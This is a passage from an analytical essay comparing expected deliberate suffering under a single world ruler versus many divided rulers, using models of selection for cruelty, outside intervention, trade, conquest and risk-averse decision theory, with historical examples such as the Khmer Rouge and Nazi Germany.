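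Studies of workplaces have better comparison groups, but the positions they cover carry much less power. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from organisations, compared with 1.9% in community samples. The 12.9% figure comes from only three studies with 668 people in total, and its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. It is also weak evidence about leaders, and no evidence about rulers, because the studies covered 203 American managers and executives, 261 Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and 204 workers at an Australian advertising agency, almost half of them in low-level jobs.

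Landay, Harms and Credé's *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) combined 92 samples on psychopathy and leadership. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, with a correlation of about 0.07, and slightly less effective once they led. That correlation explains about half of one percent of the variation in who becomes a leader, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths dominate the top of ordinary organisations.

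However, a weak correlation between psychopathic tendencies and success in gaining power can matter more when competition is severe. Suppose, for illustration, that both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.07. The most psychopathic 1% of people would then be about 1.6 times as likely as others to reach a position that one person in a hundred attains, 2.4 times as likely if one in a million attains it, and about 3 times as likely if one in ten billion does. This assumes that a correlation found in ordinary organisations also holds in a struggle for control of the world, and it may not. Managers answer to employers and courts and usually cannot kill competitors, so a lack of scruples could help far more where killing is possible.

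### What power does to its holders

Apart from selection, a sole ruler could turn out worse than a minor one because power itself might make people crueller. Bendahan and colleagues tested a milder version of this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders divided money between themselves and their followers, and those with more followers and more freedom of choice took more for themselves at the group's expense.

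In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. Power may therefore widen the difference between good and bad rulers, which would make selection even more important.

In *The Destructive Nature of Power Without Status* (2012), Fast, Halevy and Galinsky studied behavior closer to cruelty than taking money is. Participants chose tasks for a partner to perform, some of them demeaning, such as barking like a dog. Participants who had power over their partner but a role that others looked down on chose more demeaning tasks than those who had both power and status. If the same were true of rulers, a despised ruler of a minor state might treat subjects worse than an admired ruler of the world would.

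These were brief experiments with low stakes, and nobody knows whether the results extend to lifelong power over millions. If they do, the model can be used to work out the effect on expected suffering. Suppose 1% of rulers are cruel when they take office, ruling a tenth of the world turns another 1% cruel, and ruling all of it turns another 3% cruel. Expected suffering is then 0.02H with ten rulers and 0.04H with one. If ruling a tenth of the world corrupted the same share of rulers as ruling all of it, expected suffering would be higher than without corruption, but dividing the world would not reduce it.

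### Ambition or agreement

A sole ruler is dangerous partly because people who enjoy domination have an unusually strong reason to seek total power, while most people can live well without ruling anyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that most fanatics who came to power used violent coups or revolutions, as Lenin and Mao did. They were certain of their cause, accepted great personal danger and used terror without hesitation. A very kind person would probably not attempt a coup and would be bad at it. But the essay says that fanatics and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to try.

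Screening might miss the worst candidates. Althaus and Baumann point out that doctors mostly diagnose malevolent people who get into trouble, such as impulsive criminals. Someone equally callous but patient, clever and charming can avoid detection for life, and can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. Many dictators presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Althaus and Baumann therefore call for measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate, and suggest asking a candidate's former colleagues as one possibility.

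A test for sadism would also miss many people with a retributive motive. In the survey on hell, support for creating a hell correlated only modestly with sadism (0.25). It correlated somewhat more strongly, but still modestly, with signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

A singleton could also form without a coup, under a leader whom many independent groups had to approve. A cruel candidate would then have to deceive all of them. Suppose ten groups can each veto a candidate, and each has a 30% chance of recognising and blocking a cruel one and a 5% chance of mistakenly blocking a decent one. A cruel candidate gets past all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and a decent one with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The ratio of these probabilities, the selection factor, is about 1/21, so if 1% of candidates are cruel, the approved leader is cruel about 0.05% of the time.

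That result depends on the groups judging independently. If they all relied on the same biography and interview, ten vetoes would be no better than one, and the approved leader would be cruel about 0.7% of the time.

Fanatics are also bad at forming the broad coalitions that such an agreement would require. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that they tend to regard rival fanatics as mortal enemies and moderates as weak or corrupt. Communists and religious fundamentalists, for example, have usually denounced each other. There are exceptions, such as Hitler and Stalin, who cooperated for almost two years. But a movement that can seize a capital with a few thousand devoted followers may be unable to persuade most of the world to accept its rule.

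A singleton could also be governed by a group instead of a single leader. Suppose 20% of people want to create a hell, and a hundred people chosen by lot govern the world by majority vote. The chance that supporters of a hell hold a majority is less than one in a billion. If the world were instead divided equally among the same hundred people, those supporters would control a fifth of it on average.

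This calculation assumes that the other 80% would vote against creating a hell, but they might not. In the survey's samples from China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 51% to 57% agreed with the statement about creating hell when it was considered on its own. Many of them answered the other questions inconsistently, so debate might change their minds. But a vote held in anger soon after an atrocity could favor creating a hell. A determined minority might also trade its votes on other matters for a prison that the majority would rather not think about.

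An agreement would also have to last. If 1% of contenders are cruel, the chance of a cruel sole ruler is 0.2% with careful screening and 4.8% with a ruthless contest. Dividing power equally among all the contenders would give cruel people 1% of it. A singleton would average the same 1% if its rules broke down often enough that ruthless contests decided who ruled about 17% of the time. Separate states would have no advantage in this respect if their rules broke down as often, because each breakdown would put less of the world at risk but there would be more states in which one could happen.

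## Would other powerful actors stop a cruel one, or could it outgrow them?

When a cruel ruler takes over one state among many, the others might invade, pay him to stop, sell him what he needs or lose a war to him. The equal-expectation result, however, assumes that actors leave one another's victims alone and keep the shares they started with. Without those assumptions, the effect of dividing power depends on how the other states behave. The rest of this section still assumes that harm is proportional to resources, and the numbers in its examples are again illustrative.

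### Checks from outside and inside

Let d be the probability that outsiders stop a cruel ruler before he does any harm. Expected suffering in the divided world is (1 − d) × pH instead of pH. If p, each ruler's chance of being cruel, is 10% and d is 30%, expected suffering falls from 0.1H to 0.07H. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relied on this kind of outside help when they expected a minority of aligned AI systems to protect people elsewhere.

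A singleton has no outside actors to stop a cruel ruler, but its own courts, voters or generals might. If they do so with probability s, expected suffering under the singleton is (1 − s) × pH, and division is better when d is larger than s.

Separate states can also have internal checks, so a cruel ruler would have to get past those as well as outside opposition. If internal checks work half the time everywhere and outsiders stop 30% of the cruel rulers those checks miss, expected suffering is 0.05H under the singleton and 0.035H in the divided world. The singleton has lower expected suffering only if its internal checks are better than those of the states it replaces. If its checks worked 80% of the time, its expected suffering would be 0.02H.

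Outsiders usually intervene late, so d has to reflect both how often they act and how much harm they prevent. A 60% chance of a rescue that prevents half the harm reduces expected suffering by 30%.

### Three regimes and their neighbours

Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks. The killing largely stopped, but about a fifth of the population had already died. Vietnam acted mainly because Khmer Rouge troops had been crossing the border and massacring Vietnamese villagers. The consequences for Vietnam were severe. China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for a decade, and the United Nations General Assembly let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat.

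The Allies ended Nazi rule in 1945, after the regime had murdered six million Jews. Britain and France had declared war because Germany invaded Poland. The United States joined only in late 1941, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests it might never have joined if the Axis powers had avoided provocations such as the attack on Pearl Harbor.

In both cases, the outsiders were responding mainly to aggression against themselves or other states. A ruler who torments only his own subjects gives his neighbours much less reason to act. North Korea's regime has held power since 1948 despite its prison camps, and it has deterred stronger countries by threatening them with enormous damage.

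Resistance from within has a worse record. According to the same essay, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Peaceful protests helped bring down the communist governments of Eastern Europe around 1989, but only after Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union had made this possible. The governments that fell to peaceful movements in the Philippines in 1986 and Tunisia in 2011 were authoritarian but not fanatical.

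This suggests that s is low once a totalitarian ruler is in place, which favours division. But the sample is tiny and leaves out cases where either kind of check succeeded. If a court keeps a would-be tyrant out of office, or a neighbour's threats make a ruler hold back, the atrocity that would have put him on the list never happens.

### Why more neighbours may not mean more help

If nine neighbours each had an independent 10% chance of intervening, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. With 99 neighbours it would be almost certain. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because governments watch one another before deciding whether to send troops. Each would also prefer that another government sent them.

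The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a group is tempted to *free ride* on a public good, which means to enjoy the benefit without contributing. The larger the group, the smaller each member's share of the benefit, so large groups often fail to provide things that all their members want. The exceptions are groups that can compel members to contribute or reward those who do, and groups with one member so large that it gains even by acting alone.

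Suppose ending a tyranny would take 2% of the world's resources, and every decent ruler would give up to 5% of their own resources to end it. If nine decent rulers each held a tenth of the world's resources, they would together give up to 4.5% of the world's resources, more than enough to end the tyranny, but none would give more than 0.5% alone. A single decent ruler with the entire 90% would give the 2%, having nobody to leave the job to. A neighbour with 40% would be just willing to act alone.

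Dividing resources among more rulers also weakens the tyrant, but it reduces what each neighbour would contribute to removing him. Suppose removing him takes resources equal to a fifth of his own. With ten equal rulers, that is 2% of the world's resources, and each neighbour would contribute at most 0.5%. With a hundred, it is 0.2%, and each would contribute at most 0.05%. Removing him takes four neighbours in both cases. The larger group has more potential partners, but also more rulers who can hope that four others will volunteer.

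Free riding is possible even when every outsider is strong enough to act alone. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). If each outsider values the rescue twice as much as what it would lose by acting, and they choose without consulting one another, each holds back just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. A sole outsider always acts, but the chance that at least one acts is 75% with two outsiders and 54% with nine, and it approaches 50% as the number grows.

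The outsiders in Diekmann's model cannot talk to each other, but governments can form alliances and agree on what each will contribute. A few large states can organise an alliance more easily than hundreds of small ones can, so a moderately divided world might restrain cruel rulers better than a finely divided one.

### Reasons to stand by

Free riding is a problem only if outsiders want the cruelty to end. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons why they might be unable or unwilling to stop it.

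If defence becomes much easier than attack, a weak ruler could hold off far stronger opponents, as nuclear weapons already allow some states to do. Difficulty also makes others less willing to intervene, since people who would make a small sacrifice to rescue strangers might refuse to make a large one.

Norms of national sovereignty usually help keep the peace, but they also protect governments that abuse their own people. Many citizens of democracies hesitate to condemn practices associated with a foreign religion or culture because they fear interference amounts to colonialism or that others will call them bigots. Some outsiders may care little about distant suffering, and may care even less if the victims are digital minds whose capacity to suffer is in doubt.

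Outsiders sometimes help a cruel ruler because he is useful against someone else. The Allies supported Stalin against Hitler. During the Cold War, the United States backed coups by authoritarian leaders against elected left-leaning governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. A tyrant has more opportunities to find such a patron in a world with several competing powers.

Rivalry may also make people crueller. Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the German vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933, as each movement's violence helped the other to recruit. That struggle took place inside one state, so the same could happen under a singleton. But if hatred between separate states raised each ruler's chance of being cruel from 10% to 15%, outsiders would have to prevent a third of the harm to bring expected suffering back to 0.1H.

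Splitting power would also lower expected suffering if outside restraint works mainly against weak rulers. Vietnam could defeat the Khmer Rouge alone, but nobody seriously tried to invade China to stop Mao. If neighbours prevent 60% of the harm by rulers of a tenth of the world but only 10% of the harm by rulers of half, the remaining harm grows faster than a ruler's share, as it does with a convex harm function. Small states with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, can be exceptions.

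### Paying a cruel ruler to stop

Neighbours who can't or won't fight might be able to bargain. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges between people with different moral views, after which each side believes that the world is better or that their obligations are better met. In an example from the EA Forum's *Moral trade*, Greg cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. Greg would like Paul to become a vegetarian, and Paul would like Greg to donate to an anti-poverty charity. If each does what the other wants, both can think the world has improved.

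Governments and aid groups have sometimes paid captors to release people. Between 1963 and 1989, West Germany paid East Germany to release more than 30,000 political prisoners. In 1944, a Jewish committee in Budapest paid SS officers to let about 1,700 people leave Hungary, and they eventually reached Switzerland. But that deal saved only a small share of Hungary's Jews. The same year, the Germans and their Hungarian helpers deported more than 400,000 of them, most to Auschwitz.

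Other actors can bargain with a cruel ruler only if he wants something else more than he wants the cruelty. A sadist who needs only a palace full of victims is hard to bargain with, because he may already have everything else he wants. A zealot who wants the universe for a paradise of believers might give up a hell in return for more galaxies to put the paradise in. His promise would have to cover the new galaxies too, or the trade would give him more room for punishment.

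Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is fairly hopeful about moral trade in general. In one example, most people want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to fill other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Both groups can get nearly everything they want if the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest. Superintelligent AI might make such agreements easier by enforcing contracts reliably and finding bargains that people would miss.

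The most promising bargains are between people with what Forethought calls resource-compatible views, meaning the same resources can satisfy both at once. For instance, if some people valued bliss and others wisdom, a society could be both blissful and wise. A similar bargain might give a sadist convincing but unconscious imitations of victims, which would satisfy someone who enjoys the appearance of pain but not someone who wants real people to feel it.

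### Selling to a cruel ruler

Trade can also increase deliberate suffering. Forethought's example of gains from trade is a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them while owning only a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most other owners prefer money. A cruel ruler could buy distant galaxies in the same way if his neighbours had no use for them and did not care what happened there.

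Suppose one of ten equal rulers is cruel. He gives his neighbours half of his territory, which is near theirs, in exchange for 35% of the world's resources in remote places. He now holds 40%, so expected suffering rises from 0.1H to 0.4H. If the neighbours instead compensated him for giving up nine tenths of his cruelty, expected suffering would fall from 0.1H to 0.01H. A singleton could make neither trade because it has nobody to trade with.

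Whether trade helps or hurts therefore depends on how much the other actors care about the victims. A compassionate ruler who was willing and able to offer more for the same galaxies could buy them to keep them from the cruel ruler. Actors whose compassion only leads them to leave others alone would not prevent the sale.

Payment also rewards people for threatening to be cruel. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract money from someone who does. Forethought warns that even a small chance of people carrying out such threats could destroy much of the value of a world in which many groups bargain. Suffering caused this way is not deliberate in the sense used here. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions that agents might change their own preferences, for example by coming to value suffering, to strengthen their bargaining position.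 If any did come to value suffering, bargaining would have increased the number of actors that are cruel in the full sense.

### Can anyone bargain with a fanatic?

Fanatics may refuse to trade at all. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they hold *sacred values*, which they will not exchange for anything. Someone who sees punishing sinners as a sacred duty would be insulted by an offer of money to spare them, and research on sacred values suggests that such offers can make agreement harder. Some aims also rule out any compromise. The Nazis, for example, sought to eliminate all Jews, so no arrangement could satisfy both sides.

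Even a fanatic who wanted to trade might find no partners. People readily believe a fanatic's threat to harm those he considers evil but have reason to doubt his promise to spare them. Hitler, for example, broke his non-aggression pact with Stalin after less than two years. A promise to stop torturing people in secret prisons would be especially hard to check without inspectors.

David Althaus suggests in a forum comment that fanaticism could matter more in a rich future. Today, much political disagreement is about how to create jobs or make things affordable. If abundance settled those questions, the remaining disputes would be about what people ultimately value, and fanatics might refuse to compromise on that.

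Forethought also concludes that two actors whose desires grow in proportion to the available resources will usually gain little from trade, because each wants every galaxy used in its own particular way. A cruel actor whose harm rises linearly with its resources would probably be one of these actors. Bargaining is therefore least promising with the actors whose harm depends most on how much they control.

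The objection applies more strongly to sincere believers than to the regimes they lead, because fanatical movements also include opportunists and conformists. The SS officers in Budapest, for example, accepted bribes. Bribery may save some victims without changing the policy that threatens the rest.

### Separate domains or common rules?

Actors could divide the world in advance and agree on rules for what each may do with its part. MacAskill once imagined giving everyone an equal portion of the universe and letting them trade from there. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that he now seems more pessimistic about such proposals. The paper also warns that broad sovereignty would give fanatics unchecked power inside their domains.

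The alternative is to pool decisions, so that everyone has a vote on what happens everywhere. Fanatics in the minority would then lose the vote, unless they traded their support on other matters for harmful concessions. Requiring more than a simple majority would make it harder for them to get their way, but could also let a minority veto things that would be very good for almost everyone else.

The essay then suggests a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being, and describes it as possibly the most important provision of any future constitution. Under such a law, each actor would keep its resources and decide how to use them, but torture would be illegal in every domain. If enforcement worked 90% of the time, expected suffering would fall from 0.1H to 0.01H.

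Governments can ban atrocities by treaty and still not enforce the ban. Cambodia joined the Genocide Convention in 1950, but the treaty did not lead any government to rescue Cambodians from the Khmer Rouge. A binding duty to contribute troops or money would reduce free riding, for which compulsion is one of Olson's remedies. But an enforcement body able to defeat any member state would be hard to resist. If a cruel person gained control of it and could redirect its forces, the world would face most of the dangers of a singleton.

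A narrow mandate and divided control would reduce that danger, as they would for a body that inspects laboratories. The essay leaves open how anyone could monitor compliance between galaxies, where a message might take millions of years to arrive.

### Conquest, one unit at a time

A cruel actor might also take over its neighbours. In a simple model, the world has ten equal units, and a cruel actor holds one while decent actors hold the other nine. The cruel actor fights for one unit at a time, gaining a unit if it wins and giving one up if it loses, until it holds all ten or none.

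If every fight is even, the cruel actor ends up with everything 10% of the time. An even fight doesn't change its average holdings, because it is as likely to gain a unit as to lose one. It starts with one unit, so its average holdings at the end must also be one unit. Since it ends with either ten units or none, it must have a 10% chance of ending with ten.

Even fights therefore make expected suffering the same again under one ruler and under many. A cruel actor certainly controls a tenth of the world at the start and has a 10% chance of controlling everything at the end, so expected suffering is 0.1H both times. Dividing the world is then equivalent to the lottery, because each contender's chance of winning equals its initial share.

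A small advantage in each fight has a much larger effect on the final outcome. Let a be the cruel actor's chance of winning a fight and x = (1 − a)/a, the ratio of its chance of losing to its chance of winning. Its probability of conquering the world is

(1 − x) / (1 − x¹⁰).

The derivation resembles the one for even fights, except that the quantity whose average stays constant is now x raised to the number of units the cruel actor holds. This quantity starts at x and ends at x¹⁰ if the cruel actor wins or 1 if it loses everything. Setting the average final value equal to x gives the formula.

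| Chance of winning each fight | Chance of conquering the world from one unit in ten | From one unit in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5% | less than one in a billion |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 55% | 21% | 18% |

If the cruel actor wins 55% of its fights, expected suffering is 0.21H, about twice what it would be if one of the ten were made sole ruler at random. If it wins 45%, expected suffering is 0.035H. With a hundred units, a random draw gives 0.01H, and winning 55% of fights multiplies that by 18. Finer division makes it more important whether cruelty helps or hinders an actor in war, because an actor starting with one unit has to win more fights to gain total control.

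### When the odds depend on size

Real opponents are rarely equally matched throughout a campaign, because each victory makes the winner stronger. In a different model, the cruel actor meets its nine neighbours one after another. Each battle is for everything the two sides have, and each side's chance of winning equals its fraction of their combined resources. The cruel actor has an even chance in the first battle, a two-thirds chance in the second and a nine-tenths chance in the last. Its chance of winning all nine is

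1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 9/10 = 1/10.

The result is 10% again, because the growing chance of victory balances the growing amount that the cruel actor would lose in a defeat.

The neighbours do far better if they resist together. If fights are again over one unit at a time, but the cruel actor's chance of winning each one equals its current share of the world, it has a 10% chance in the first fight because it faces the combined strength of the other nine. Its chance of eventually conquering everything is only 1 in 512, or 0.2%. Free riding could therefore matter more for conquest than for rescue, since neighbours who each wait for someone else to resist may have to fight the conqueror one by one.

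An alliance is a weaker defence against a cruel actor that is already large. In the same model, an actor that starts with nine units loses everything only one time in 512. Unequal division could leave the decent actors too weak to protect themselves even if they all cooperated.

### Does cruelty help in war?

Fanatics have some lasting disadvantages in war. They make enemies easily, are bad at forming broad coalitions and sometimes let doctrine guide strategy. Islamic State spent resources holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that the group's entire budget may have been about $2 billion a year at its peak, while the United States, which supported the coalition against it, spent hundreds of billions on its military.

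Fanatics also start from a weak position today. Liberal democracies produce roughly 75% of the world's output. Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan lost their wars, and the Soviet Union collapsed under economic exhaustion and political pressure at home. The essay argues that the disadvantages of dogmatism accumulate, so fanatics should do worse the longer the competition lasts. They could avoid this decline by acquiring a decisive technology early.

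Cruel actors also have advantages that could help them gain ground. Fanatics use methods that others reject, as Iran did when it sent child soldiers to attack in human waves. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their militaries than authoritarian states. A dictator can pursue a plan for decades without facing an election, and people may give in to his threats because they believe he would accept a catastrophic war. Some of these traits also help a contender become the first sole ruler.

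Fanatics can also expand without winning battles. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Communism also spread within a few decades, largely through revolutions. Religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people, which could slowly increase their numbers.

History doesn't support giving cruel actors a constant advantage or disadvantage in the model. Fanatical regimes gained enormous territory up to the early 1940s and later lost most of it. Their worst defeats came after they attacked stronger opponents, so a more cautious regime might have lasted longer. Cruel actors also need not be fanatics. A sadist without an ideology would have fewer devoted followers but might judge his enemies' strength more accurately. As the essay concludes, the current balance of power makes fanaticism more likely to be defeated than to win completely. But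 this depends partly on where the competition begins, and fanatics may not be at a disadvantage in every fight.

### What if cruel rule never ended?

Fighting might also stop before anyone won. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers a lasting balance of power plausible because the world has been divided throughout history, several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and nuclear weapons deter conquest. In January 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 74% probability that transformative AI would arrive in a world with several major powers. The figure was closer to 50% at some point in 2024.

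If the borders then became permanent, each cruel ruler would keep what he had. If this happened after any number of even fights, expected suffering would still be 0.1H, because even fights don't change the cruel actor's average share.

Permanent rule matters more because it would remove the ways cruel regimes end. AI could strengthen surveillance, censorship and propaganda until no rebellion could succeed. Death has also been an important check on tyrants, and it would limit a singleton's ruler as it does the ruler of any other state. Stalin's successors released large numbers of prisoners within a few years of his death. But longer lives, or computer copies of human brains, could let a dictator rule indefinitely.

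Suppose internal causes give a cruel regime a 1% chance of falling each year, and its neighbours, if it has any, add another 1%. The average duration of cruel rule is then:

| What new technology prevents | Singleton | One ruler among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 years | about 50 years |
| Internal overthrow and succession | forever | 100 years |
| Outside intervention | 100 years | 100 years |
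| Both | forever | forever |

If decent rulers follow the cruel ones, expected suffering is proportional to how long the cruel ones stay in power. Division helps most if technology makes rebellion impossible but leaves states open to invasion. It doesn't help if states become impossible to invade, because each cruel ruler is then as secure as a single ruler with no rivals.

Permanence would also protect decent regimes. If 0.1% of decent regimes turned cruel each year and 1% of cruel ones fell, cruel regimes would eventually hold power about 9% of the time, whatever the starting point. If the initial chance of cruelty were only 1%, freezing institutions would therefore be better than letting them change. If neighbours doubled the rate at which cruel regimes fell, the long-run figure would be about 5%.

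*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns particularly about a future in which fanatics permanently hold a small part of the universe, since even 1% of the accessible universe could mean astronomical suffering. If there are several billion reachable galaxies, 1% is tens of millions, each with room for far more victims than have ever lived on Earth. The essay adds that trying to remove fanatics from power at any cost would itself risk conflict.

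That warning is about the absolute amount of suffering and doesn't show that a singleton would be safer. If harm is proportional to resources, fanatics who are certain to hold 1% of the universe create the same expected suffering as a singleton with a 1% chance of being equally fanatical. A singleton would create five times that expected suffering if its chance of being fanatical were 5%, and a fifth of it if the chance were 0.2%.

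## If expected suffering is equal, does the spread of outcomes matter?

If every ruler has a 10% chance of being cruel, expected suffering is 0.1H under either a sole ruler or ten independent rulers with equal shares, but the total varies much less with ten. Someone who counts every unit of suffering equally and wants the lowest expected total has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Some other ways of judging the outcomes favour the ten rulers, and others favour the sole ruler.

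### Squares, square roots and thresholds

The table sets H equal to 1. A lower number is better in every row.

| What the evaluator wants to minimise | Sole ruler | Ten rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total suffering | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected square of the total | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Expected square root of the total | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance of any deliberate cruelty | 10% | 65% |
| Chance of a total of at least 0.2H | 10% | 26% |
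| Chance of a total of at least 0.3H | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of a total of at least 0.5H | 10% | 0.16% |

The 0.019 is the sum of the variance (0.009) and the square of the average (0.01). Squaring the total means counting twice as much suffering as more than twice as bad. This is a claim about how to judge a total, whereas the harm function describes how much suffering a ruler produces. Someone can believe that harm is exactly proportional to resources and still square the total.

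The preferred arrangement changes when the threshold rises from 0.2H to 0.3H. The threshold matters even more when resources are divided more finely, because the total is then likely to be close to its average of 0.1H. With a hundred rulers, the total has about a 98% chance of reaching 0.05H and about a 0.2% chance of reaching 0.2H.

Thresholds have odd consequences when taken literally. Someone who cares only about avoiding a total of 0.5H must prefer a certainty of 0.4H to a 1% chance of 0.5H, even though the certainty has eighty times the expected suffering. Someone who cares only about avoiding any cruelty must regard a world with one cruel region in a hundred as no better than a world ruled entirely by one cruel actor.

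Squaring avoids these jumps, and standard decision theory permits it. Under expected utility theory, people should maximise the probability-weighted average of a number attached to each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that even someone who cares only about total welfare may use any increasing function of that total as the number. The theory alone therefore doesn't require anyone to be neutral about risk.

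But squaring can favour an arrangement that is worse for everybody. Suppose each of the ten rulers has a 20% chance of being cruel, while a sole ruler would have a 10% chance. The ten rulers score 0.056 and the sole ruler scores 0.10, so squaring favours the ten, even though every person's risk of living under a cruel ruler has doubled. It would favour them until each had about a 28% chance of being cruel.

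This conflicts with the *ex ante Pareto principle*, roughly that we ought to choose one option over another if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. The economist John Harsanyi combined this principle with expected utility theory and impartiality to derive a form of utilitarianism. His result covers only fixed populations, so it doesn't settle cases in which a cruel ruler creates new victims. For people who will exist anyway, his result is a strong reason to add up their suffering without squaring the total.

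The absence of rescuers and the loss of everything good don't justify squaring suffering, though a defender of squaring might argue that they make a wholly cruel world worse than the sum of its victims' pain. Rescue reduces suffering, so the expected total already includes its effect. Losing everything good is also bad, but it is a separate harm from suffering.

### Is a hell ten times larger ten times as bad?

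*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), co-written by William MacAskill, contains a thought experiment very similar to the lottery and the division. In "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or create a technology that will either make the hell ten times larger or end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins. If a hell ten times larger is exactly ten times as bad, the technology is worth the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten.

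The paper describes this proportional view as at least fairly plausible, though not obvious. It contrasts hells with utopias, which don't seem to become nearly ten times better when made ten times larger. It also argues that badness has no limit, because one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

The second argument supports less than the first. A square root also grows without limit, so a person could accept that badness is unlimited, still think a hell must be four times as large to be twice as bad, and therefore prefer the sole ruler. The two arrangements are equally bad only if badness is proportional to size, and the evidence for that is an intuition about sizes nobody can picture.

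Curved valuations also depend on suffering that the choice doesn't affect. If the universe already contains a fixed amount of suffering B, the squarer must add B to whatever the rulers cause and square the total. When B is zero, she accepts up to a 28% chance of cruelty in each of ten rulers to avoid a sole ruler with a 10% chance. When B equals H, she accepts only 13.5%, and when B is ten times H, only 10.4%. A squarer who believes that the universe already contains a great deal of suffering will therefore make nearly the same choices as someone who simply adds. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the same happens with any smooth curve, because a small stretch of a curve is almost straight. It also calls it absurd that the welfare of ancient societies or alien civilisations should affect what is best to do today.

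### Giving more weight to the worst cases

A person can count suffering in proportion to its amount and still dislike risk. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) develops a theory that allows this, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its formula, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r describes how much the person cares about improvements that happen only some of the time. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person has a convex risk function, such as r(q) = q².

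For the sole ruler, the worst outcome is −H, and there is a 90% chance of an improvement to zero. With r(q) = q², the value is

−H + 0.9² × H = −0.19H.

The same calculation for ten rulers, with an improvement of 0.1H at each step, gives −0.15H. This risk function is equivalent to drawing the world twice at random and keeping the worse result. Two draws of a sole ruler produce at least one cruel ruler 19% of the time. The cautious person prefers ten rulers, and would do so until each had about a 13% chance of being cruel.

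Buchak's theory violates the *sure-thing principle*. In one version of this principle, if you ought to choose A whether you suppose that some event happens or suppose that it doesn't, then you ought to choose A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several standard objections to theories that violate it, including that people who follow them will turn down free information and make plans they later abandon.

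Both problems arise in a variation of the lottery. Suppose the cautious person must choose between a division that is certain to cause 0.15H and a sole ruler with a 10% chance of causing H. She values these at −0.15H and −0.19H and chooses the division. Now add a 50% chance that humanity painlessly dies out before anyone takes power. The division is then worth about −0.11H and the sole ruler about −0.10H, so she chooses the sole ruler. If humanity survives, she will want to switch back to the division. Knowing this, she would rather commit today than wait to learn whether humanity survives, even if waiting has no other drawback.

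*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) objects that Buchak's theory violates *Betweenness*, the principle that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting chance decide between them. The cautious person is indifferent between a certain 0.19H and the sole ruler with a 10% chance of being cruel, but she considers a coin toss between them as bad as a certain 0.23H. The paper also objects that neither Buchak's theory nor expected utility theory allows attitudes to risk that vary with the stakes. This is a serious gap here because someone might reasonably be risk-neutral about small cruelties and risk-averse only about cosmic ones.

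Buchak's defenders can answer that we shouldn't ignore the difference between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble just to stay consistent over time. But a cautious person may reject both arrangements. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) observes that preventing extinction makes both long happy futures and long miserable ones more likely. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that decision theories that give more weight to the worst cases sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. The paper predicts that many readers will conclude that the argument's moral assumptions must be wrong, but takes no position.

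The cautious person can prefer human extinction to a sole ruler, but still prefer ten rulers to extinction. Suppose a wholly decent world is worth +1, a wholly cruel world is worth −5, and an empty world, the result of extinction, is worth zero. Both arrangements have an expected value of +0.4. With r(q) = q², however, the sole ruler is worth −0.14 and the ten rulers about +0.10.

It is also unclear whose caution should count. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* explains that, on Buchak's account, a person's attitude to risk reflects their own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. Each potential victim faces a 10% risk under both the lottery and the division, so even an extremely cautious villager has no selfish reason to care whether the neighbouring region would share her fate. Any preference for the smaller spread must therefore come from a bystander's caution about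 the total.

### Uncertainty about everything else

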